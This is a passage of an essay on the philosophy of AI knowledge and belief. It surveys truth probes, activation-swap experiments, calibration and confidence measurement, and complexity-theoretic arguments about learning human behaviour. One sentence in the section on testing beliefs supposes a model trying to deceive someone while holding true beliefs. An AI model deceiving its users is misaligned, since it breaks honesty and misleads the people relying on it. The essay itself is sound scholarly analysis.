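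Accuracy is the easiest condition to meet and can be misleading. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Better test sentences only partly solve this problem. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, and nearly all of those are also easy to check online, so a probe might be detecting how easy a statement is to check rather than whether it is true.

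More recent probes handle logic better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical transformations of those statements and on question answering. It found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models. We would expect this if more capable models represent truth more coherently, but the evidence is preliminary and the largest model tested had 70 billion weights.

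Another check measures how well a program can do from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this check to probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes classified statements about Spanish translations with 97 per cent accuracy in both models. The program given only the words scored 49 per cent. Number comparisons and Spanish translations share little vocabulary, so the activations must carry something common to both subjects.

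But probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements. They were right 55 per cent of the time in the bigger model and only 7 per cent in the smaller one, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The probe in the smaller model had presumably learned something like whether the bigger number comes first, which gives the wrong answer when "larger" becomes "smaller". These models therefore meet the conditions of coherence and uniformity for some subjects but not others.

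A believer may not have to meet the uniformity condition. If neuroscientists found that people store beliefs about faces and beliefs about sums in different ways, nobody would conclude that people lack one of the two kinds of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is a practical requirement, and that a model which tracks the truth in different ways in different domains still has beliefs in some sense. If a model fails the condition, that mostly shows that we can't read all of its beliefs with one probe.

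### Information that is there and information that does something

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. A tree's rings similarly record its age, though the tree doesn't use that information. Activations consist of thousands of numbers that may carry information about many features of the input, and only some of that information affects what the model writes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* leaves open whether the models use what its probes detect.

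Researchers can test whether a model uses what it stores by changing its activations. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false and shifted the activations along the truth direction before the models answered. They reported that this could make a model treat false statements as true. This is evidence that the model uses the truth direction, but sorting statements into true and false is a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better test, in which a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that uses that state as a belief might recommend the newspaper.

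Such tests are harder to interpret than tests of grammar. If we change the state for "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But to predict what a change of belief will do, we also need to know what the model is trying to achieve. A model trying to deceive someone would need true beliefs as much as an honest one, but it would write different things.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how training to predict text can produce a truth direction in a tiny network. Each training sequence contained two claims, and when one was false, so was the other. The network developed a truth direction and used it to adjust how confidently it predicted the end of the second claim. This makes sense because a writer who has got one fact right will probably get the next one right. A truth direction might therefore track how reliable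 the writer seems rather than what the model itself accepts.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested how widely Claude models use a concept once it is active. For each token, they found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the *J-space*. When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contains the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest of three models and 70 per cent in the other two.

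They also tested whether the model uses the same state to answer different questions. While it was completing sentences about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced its state for "France" with the one for "China", and it gave the answer for China each time. The full experiment covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere in the network, or the method fails to find the states it uses for them.

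One of their experiments shows clearly that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and in every task they could read "Spanish" in its J-space. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. It must have used some information about the language to do that, but not the information the researchers had changed. Someone who had only read the activations could not have told which tasks used the "Spanish" in the J-space.

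Suppressing the strongest contents of the J-space left Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as good as before at multiple-choice questions and at finding answers in a passage, but much worse at questions with several steps and at a set of trivia questions. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its summary of the work that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. The trivia results suggest that this depends on how someone asks for the fact, much as people can often recognise an answer that they could not have produced.

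These experiments are good but limited evidence of use. Anthropic was studying its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one, and the method mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token. The swaps show that one state for the concept *France* feeds into several answers, but not that the model has a belief about France, which would require a state for a claim such as "Paris is in France" and some way of marking it as true. Truth probes are designed to find belief states like this, but the evidence that models use those states is weaker. So neither line of work has yet found one state that clearly meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

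### Keeping track of what other people believe

A model might have beliefs and still be bad at reasoning about them. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether language models can tell fact, belief and knowledge apart. In one task, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes even if the claim is false. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the published version, the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were right about 91 per cent of the time when asked to verify true or false statements. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead.

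The same models did much better when the belief was someone else's. In sentences beginning with phrases such as "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower when the belief was false. This suggests that they could represent a false belief but treated a user's statement of their own belief as a request to check it.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested that explanation on ten models with public weights, including some from the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026. They found that the problem remains but depends heavily on the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points, but with "seriously doubt" the models were more accurate on false claims. We would expect this from a model that checks the claim, since it is right to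 doubt something false.

Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts. For "believe" and three similar expressions, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models can therefore do the task much better than by default, though they still got about a fifth of these questions wrong when told not to check facts. Nguyen and Salim did not test the most advanced models from companies that keep their weights private, so it is unclear whether these models have the same problem.

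This research tests whether language models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true, though it is sometimes taken to show that they don't know anything. A small child can know where her shoes are and still get confused about where her brother thinks they are. The results matter more to followers of Sellars, who think that knowing something requires being able to give and assess reasons. A model that confuses "you believe this" with "this is true" will be bad at reasoning with someone about either claim.

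### Which definitions current systems meet

By Austin's standard, current language models probably know many common facts. They answer most questions about them correctly, and the France experiment shows that at least some of the answers draw on a shared state. But a high average score does not show that a model knows a particular fact. Showing that requires testing the fact along with the consequences that matter for the purpose at hand, and the result may differ between the capital of France and the dose of a rare drug.

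No current model or person meets Sartwell's definition as Fierro and colleagues state it. If we weaken it to cover only a reasonable sample of consequences, it becomes much like Austin's.

Whether a model meets the traditional definition of knowledge depends partly on what counts as justification. If a justification is a good set of reasons that the model can produce on request, even a small model from 2024 had one for the platypus. If the reasons must also explain why the model gave its answer, researchers have to intervene in the model to check that they do. The spider experiment is encouraging because the answer "8" did depend on the step about the spider, which is the reason a person would give. It is harder to say what the reasons would be for a fact that the model simply absorbed in training.

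Williamson denies that any set of conditions added to true belief amounts to knowledge. Experiments therefore can't settle whether a model knows something in his sense, even if it passes every test for the other definitions.

Zagzebski's definition is partly testable. Researchers can test whether a model relies on good sources, ignores bad ones, and changes its answer when a source turns out to be wrong. If a model does all of this reliably because its developers rewarded correct answers, someone who thinks such training can give a system the aim of getting things right will take the results as evidence that it knows. Goddu and colleagues, who hold that a model has no tasks of its own, could accept the same results and still deny that it has any aims.

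## Whether a language model's probabilities are degrees of confidence

A chatbot that gives a different address for a bookshop each time it is asked seems unsure where the shop is. Researchers often express this as a number, such as 40 per cent confidence in an answer. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who ascribe credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible that the models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, the usual measurements may not track them, in which case the published figures could be mostly false.

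### What scientists mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street argue that reading "the model is 75 per cent confident" as shorthand for a fact about tokens would work only for claims of the form "this token comes next", whereas scientists ascribe confidence about all sorts of subjects. The figure might instead be a signal that engineers train a model to give so that users know how far to rely on its answers, in which case it would not matter whether anything in the model corresponded to the number. But many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they worry that a model could seem well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own to misreport.

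This is a good argument about researchers who talk about honesty, but it fits others less well. Economists often treat a credence as a number they can infer from someone's choices, without claiming that it is a state in her head. Keeling and Street call this the *behaviourist* interpretation. On the *mentalist* interpretation, credences are real mental states that help cause what she does. They thought scientists meant the mentalist kind, partly because nobody was offering models' choices as evidence of their credences. Some researchers now do, and leave open whether this evidence shows that models have mental states.

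Someone could argue that models have mentalist credences because these best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about what is where. Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because the model might succeed by using statistical patterns in language. But that is a rival explanation only if using such patterns rules out having credences, and Keeling and Street do not show that it does.

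They are more persuasive about probes that read truth from a network's activations. A probe could succeed even if the state it detected were a desire, as long as the model's desires happened to match the facts. A state that separates true claims from false ones also need not come in degrees.

### Three ways to get a number

Keeling and Street illustrate the usual measurements with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

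- Ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it writes "75%", its credence is supposedly 0.75.
- Ask it 100 times who directed the film. If it names Fincher 95 times, its credence is about 0.95. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence is about 0.4.
- Give it the statement that Fincher directed the film, ask "True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True".

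Keeling and Street object to relying on a model's stated confidence because the software draws each token at random, so a model that writes "75%" now might write "90%" next time. This objection seems weak, since averaging many varying answers can still give a rough estimate, and Keeling and Street accept that people's reports of their own confidence may also be only roughly accurate. A more serious worry is that models learned from text in which people say how sure they are. A model might write "I'm 90% sure" because people tend to write that after similar questions, regardless of what is going on in the network.

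### Temperature

The other two measurements depend on the temperature setting. The network first gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes all the numbers positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1.

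If "True" has a score of 2, "False" has a score of 1, and we ignore all other tokens, then the probability of "True" at a temperature of 1 is e²/(e² + e¹), or 7.39/10.11, which is about 73 per cent. The same scores give different probabilities at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Scores divided by temperature | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 73% |
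| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 62% |

Changing the temperature does not change anything the network has learned, so it would be odd if this made the network more confident about who directed *Fight Club*. A user can also restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. If she restricts it enough, the model will give the same answer every time and look certain.

One reply is that a temperature of 1 is not an arbitrary setting, because developers typically train a model at that temperature, and training adjusts the weights so that the resulting probabilities fit the text. If any setting reveals the model's confidence, it should be this one, with the software drawing from all the tokens. Keeling and Street accept that this could deal with the distortion, but they point out that we still need a reason to think the undistorted probabilities are credences. The reply also suits a base model better than a chatbot,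 because a chatbot's later training rewards helpful or correct answers, so its probabilities no longer simply estimate which token comes next in a body of text.

### From tokens to claims

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, whereas a language model's softmax function assigns probabilities to tokens. Suppose someone asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model gives 60 per cent to "Yes", 10 per cent to "Sure", 20 per cent to "No", 8 per cent to "Probably" and 2 per cent to "Basingstoke". Keeling and Street consider three rules for getting a credence from such probabilities.

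| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: take the probability of "Yes" | 60% | 0.60 |
| Additive: add up all the ways of saying yes | 60% + 10% | 0.70 |
| Normalised: divide that by the total for yes and no | 70% / 90% | 0.78 |

The simple rule leaves out "Sure", which means the same as "Yes" here. The additive rule gives credences of 0.7 in the claim and 0.2 in its denial, which do not add up to 1. The normalised rule fixes this by excluding all other answers. That seems right for "Basingstoke" but wrong for "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to combine an 8 per cent chance of writing "Probably" with a 60 per cent chance of writing "Yes". The figures may also change if we ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead, and we would need a reason to prefer one wording.

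*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, is an attempt to measure uncertainty about meanings instead of words. Researchers collect several answers to a question and sort them into groups with the same meaning, so that "David Fincher" and "Fincher directed it" go together. A second model usually does the sorting. The researchers then add up the probability of each group and calculate

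−Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the probability of group g. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly over more groups. If 95 answers name Fincher and 5 name Tarantino, it is about 0.29. For the split of 40, 35 and 25, it is about 1.56.

A model that phrases the same answer in ten ways therefore no longer looks unsure. But different answers don't always indicate doubt. A model asked to name any city in France may say Lyon, Lille and Nice on different occasions without being unsure that all three are French. The measure works best when a question has a single right answer, and even then a model that always makes the same mistake will score zero for uncertainty. Anyone who thinks, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that outputs have no meaning could add that the researchers supply the meanings when they sort the answers.

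### Calibration

A measure of confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right, and base models, which developers have not yet turned into chatbots, do well at this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the questions for which that share is 70 per cent. Over more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion weights.

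Nobody had trained the models to do this. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by supposing that a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70 per cent, but those answers are right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of those answers. Training should produce such an easy improvement, but only if the network can estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer before it writes the first word.

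They expected calibration to fail where these conditions do not hold, and it often did. Many chatbots were overconfident. In one family of models, a version trained on examples of good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between answers did not. Base models also lost their calibration in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, presumably because they could not predict which answer it would reach. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly more common than the alternatives, so the agreement between answers understated their reliability.

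Good calibration does not show that a model has credences. An insurer's table of house fires can be well calibrated without having any. The explanation for the calibration is more interesting, because it requires a network to carry information about its own likely answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small addition to each of several models to predict the spread of the model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. But a model could have this information about what it will answer without having any view about whether the answer is true.

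### Changing confidence in the light of evidence

If the figures are credences, we can ask whether they change as Bayesian norms require. Evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, by adding passages to questions. Some passages supported the right answer, some contradicted it, some were irrelevant, and others gave a lucky route to the right answer, such as a guess.

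The models raised their confidence when they received good evidence but did not consistently follow the other two rules. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 93 per cent with no passage, 99 per cent with a supporting one and 86 per cent with an irrelevant one. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74 to 93 per cent when it received misleading explanations, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent.

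These averages are a poor test of Bayes' rule, though, because they record confidence in whatever answer the model gave. Suppose a passage wrongly says that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, and the model answers "chloroplasts" with 80 per cent confidence. Its confidence in the right answer, mitochondria, may have fallen as it should, given the passage. Kim and colleagues also did not test people, who might have been distracted by the irrelevant passages too.

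Their more telling finding is that stronger evidence in a passage, such as a controlled experiment instead of an eyewitness report, generally raised the models' stated confidence and the consistency of their answers, but not their token probabilities. If all three methods measured the same credence, their results should have risen together. This supports Keeling and Street's doubts about the measurements, at least for those models.

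Models have failed other tests of this kind. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models could not report credences that obeyed basic laws of probability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an earlier test by Falck and colleagues based on the *martingale property*, the requirement that your credences not drift in a predictable direction when you have learned nothing new. For instance, if a model sees some coin tosses and then makes up more, the invented tosses are not evidence about the coin, so on average they should not change its predictions. The models that Falck and colleagues tested violated this requirement.

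Recent systems do much better when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play Twenty Questions and identify invented proteins from the results of invented experiments, so that they could not have memorised the answers. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers for which there is no formula.

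This shows that the systems can do Bayesian calculations, which is not quite the same as having credences that match the results. A statistician can calculate that her flight is almost certainly safe and still grip the armrest in fear. To judge how confident she is, we would look at what she does as well as the figure she writes down, and we can do the same with a model.

### Whether the number guides what a model does

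Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers and decisions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, three prompts asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision. One decision prompt might tell the model to test a patient if the chance of disease is above one third. Another might say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who wants the best average result should use a cut-off of one third in all three.

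Smolin and Wilder inferred one degree of belief per case from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for an equivalent decision.

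*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' decisions draw on information that their stated probabilities leave out. They must do so if, among patients given the same probability of being ill, those a model chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than those it does not. The paper found this effect in simplified diagnosis tasks, but it was small for the strongest models.

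So stated confidence now seems a much better measure than Keeling and Street could assume in 2024, at least for yes-or-no matters and capable models. That is good evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense, but weaker evidence for a mental state, because a model might make a fresh estimate for every prompt, and the estimates would agree because they came from the same description of the patient. Smolin and Wilder also found that, when two models reasoned about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written. Any credence in such a case belongs partly to the conversation, as Chalmers would expect.

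To test for credence in the mentalist sense, researchers have to change something inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) changed the internal activations of models that could decline to answer. This changed how often they declined, and about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence. The models also adjusted when told how sure they had to be before answering. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a credence that helps to cause behaviour, although declining to answer is only one of many things we expect an unsure person to do.

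An older study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found a simpler signal. It broke a network's activations into separate features and found some that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Altering these features affected whether a chatbot refused to answer questions about, say, an athlete. This counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that nothing internal lies behind a model's "I don't know". But recognising a name is different from having a degree of confidence in a particular claim, since you may know who an athlete is and have no idea where she was born.

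It is harder to tell whether models can report such states. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4o and two other models strongly overstated their confidence, and that when asked to reconsider, they often gave a second answer worse than the first. It concluded that they had no coherent sense of confidence. The 2026 results suggest that this no longer holds for the best models, but a model could report its confidence accurately without introspection. It might judge its chances by how hard the question is, just as a teacher can often guess which questions a student will get wrong. Researchers could test this by altering the signal that makes a model decline to answer, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the model's stated confidence changes.

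### Whether people's beliefs are easier to measure

Defenders of credence talk can point out that measurements of people's beliefs also depend on the method. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, the statistics blogger Jessica imagines a speaker who makes this point to an audience that won't let her say language models have beliefs. The speaker adds that people's reported beliefs often break the laws of probability and do not always explain what people decide. The audience insists that people can believe things anyway. She tries "subjective distributions" and then "belief-like representation", but the audience objects to both. By the time she reaches "pseudo-probability vectors", it is objecting to "scoring rule". The speaker is also a counterexample to Keeling and Street's claim that scientists mean words like "belief" literally, since she would happily say "probability distribution"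 instead.

Her point about people has support. Yamin and colleagues cite reviews of research in psychology and economics on how hard it is to check whether a reported belief is accurate. Nobody can observe the belief directly, and asking about it may change it or affect what the person does next. Researchers therefore often judge a method by how well the reported beliefs predict people's actions, which is also how Smolin and Wilder judge theirs.

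Language models are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so the first question cannot influence the second answer, whereas a person will usually remember what she has just said. Researchers can also keep the model's sampling temperature fixed. But they can pay a person for accurate estimates, and it is unclear what would give a model a reason to be accurate.

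The comparison with people defeats one argument against credences in machines. Different methods may give different figures for a model, but they do so for people too, and we do not conclude that people have no credences. But the comparison does not show that models have them. We have other reasons to think that people are more or less sure of things. Someone who doubts that a shop is open may ring first, leave early in case she has to go elsewhere, and feel relieved when she sees a light on. We also know from our own experience what being unsure is like. The evidence about models comes mostly from set tasks with a few possible responses, so it covers much less of what we expect from an unsure person.

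An objector might accept the comparison and conclude that nobody has exact credences, so "0.7" is an idealisation for a doctor as much as for a chatbot. This view is reasonable, but the objector could not then complain that a model's figure is less exact or stable than it looks without saying the same about the doctor's. To claim that the doctor is fairly sure and the chatbot is not, the objector would need a different reason, such as that the chatbot has nothing to lose by being wrong.

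## Whether computation in people would justify the same words for machines

Even if computationalists are right that human knowing is computation, it doesn't follow that computers can know things just because they compute. Baking is a kind of heating, and a clothes iron heats things, but that doesn't mean an iron can bake bread. Similarly, a machine that computes might not perform the computation that knowing consists in.

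*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes a more careful version, which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman gave in 1963. They wrote that AI researchers worked on the hypothesis that human thinking is entirely information processing, that scientists can fully explain these processes, and that programmers can then make a digital computer carry out any process scientists have explained.

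Developers trained language models on text without first explaining how people know facts such as where Paris is. The 1963 hypothesis could therefore be true without showing whether a particular chatbot does what people do. The argument also needs the premise that the chatbot performs the relevant computation at the level that matters for knowing.

### The level that matters

Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it, and van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the difference with sorting. In bubble sort, you go through a list again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, you take one item at a time and put it in its place among those already sorted.

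If a librarian uses insertion sort and a computer uses bubble sort, we say that both sort the books. "Sort" describes only the result, whereas "insertion sort" also describes the steps. We can ask whether "know" describes only a result or also the steps that produce it.

If "know", like "sort", described only a result, anything that reliably gave the right answers would know them, including Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a giant table. If it described a specific procedure, as "insertion sort" does, two people who remembered Paris in different ways, perhaps one by picturing a map and the other by reciting a list of capitals, could not both know where it is. The most plausible view seems to be that some features of the process matter, such as whether the same information helps to answer many different questions and whether it changes in response to evidence, but many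 of the details don't.

### Four positions

People can accept or reject the formalisation claim, in its strongest version, and can separately accept or reject literal machine knowledge.

| | Machines literally know or think | Present machines do not |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking is computation | Newell and Simon | Van Rooij and colleagues |
| It is not, or the argument does not need it to be | Cappelen and Dever | Searle |

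Simon said in 1957 that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", so he knew they could not do so yet. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a program that does a small part of what people do already counts as thinking.

Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, grant that cognition is computation, so they have to explain why engineers can't reproduce it. They quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, and offer a mathematical proof that building a human-like mind by machine learning is not feasible in practice.

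Cappelen and Dever say that machines literally understand and believe things, but their argument starts from what chatbots do and does not rely on any theory of human thought. They therefore have to explain why a conversation is good evidence of knowledge when many different processes could produce it. Someone who went further and denied that human thinking is computation would also have to say what else people and chatbots have in common that makes both knowers.

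Searle thought that running a program could never produce a mind, so he has to explain what the brain's causal powers contribute and how we could tell whether something else has them. Penrose reaches a similar position, but allows that human thought may be computation in some sense, though not of a kind that a Turing machine can perform.

It is also possible to leave the matter open, as Keeling and Street do when they call credences in language models plausible but unproven.

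Many sceptics about language models do not need to deny that human thinking is computation. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) sorts their arguments by the kind of limit the sceptics claim to find. Some sceptics say that human-level language is not a computational process. But he finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments amount to the claim that a machine could produce such language but could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues make that kind of argument.

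### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows, each recording a situation and what a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is computation, so some program that behaves as people do must exist.

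The task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program A that fits into the available memory and satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn at random, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of doing something human-like by picking a behaviour at random. The program has to beat that chance by ε(n), where n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. This margin can be tiny, as long as it does not eventually fall below 1/n^d for every fixed number d.

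Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, so picking at random succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 25.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, provided its chance of finding one is not negligible.

Even so, van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that the task is *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, whereas one whose running time doubles with every extra digit needs more than 10³⁰.

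Their proof uses a puzzle called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. You receive examples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict the single digit perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and you have to say which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the puzzle is intractable.

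Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours, and give the examples to Ingenia's method.
2. Test the program that it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

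This procedure would be fast and very probably give the right answer, which would contradict Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist. The argument also relies on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

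Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single capacity such as language or reasoning. They call such systems "decoys".

### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a mistake in the step that gives the puzzle's examples to Ingenia's method. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. A method could succeed with human behaviour and fail with these other sources. Ingenia could then have a fast method and still be unable to solve the puzzle, without contradiction.

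Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines have already learned. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so we could replace them with photographs and labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of images. The same reasoning would show that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

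Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have much worse data than Ingenia has. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring the method to cope with every possible source.

Defenders of the proof could instead argue that human behaviour is almost as varied as the sources in the proof, because people can follow all sorts of algorithms with pen and paper. Someone might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the results without the key. But other people couldn't predict them either, so this failure would hardly show that the machine was unlike a person. Guerzhoy says that anyone who repairs the proof this way has to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

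A proof that machines can learn to behave like people would probably also have to deal with *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that learned to label ImageNet had a design that suits images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim that one does, and he accepts that nobody has produced such a proof.

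His later paper also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the broad claim that creating human-like cognition is infeasible. It is less relevant to the theorem, because evolution did not work by collecting and copying examples of human behaviour.

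Guerzhoy's main objection seems right. The proof supports the conclusion that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, which computer scientists already believed. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that machines can't learn.

### What a decoy could know

Without the theorem, we need experiments to find out whether AI systems are decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. That would be reasonable if they had proved that every such system must fail, but without a proof it becomes a way to dismiss any test that a system passes. They cite tests that systems failed, but these date from 2024 or earlier.

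They also extend their conclusion to building a mind piece by piece. They argue that a fast way to make the parts and a fast way to join them would together be a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. But even if the theorem held, all the difficulty might lie in joining the parts, and a machine with only some of the parts might still know that Paris is in France.

A system can be unlike a person and still know things, just as a swan can swim without being a duck. Van Rooij and colleagues call AI systems decoys because they want to understand human cognition, and a system that differs from people in hidden ways is misleading for that purpose. It doesn't follow that the system has no knowledge of its own.

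### Predicting what people choose

Van Rooij and colleagues also object to what they call *makeism*, the view that building cognition is enough to explain it. They argue that people who hold this view confuse a model with the thing it models, and this objection does not depend on their theorem. You can accept that thinking is computation and still reject makeism, because a program that behaves like a person may not work like one.

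The dispute over Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices and presented in 2025, is partly about whether predicting people's choices reveals the process behind them. The model's critics say that it does not.

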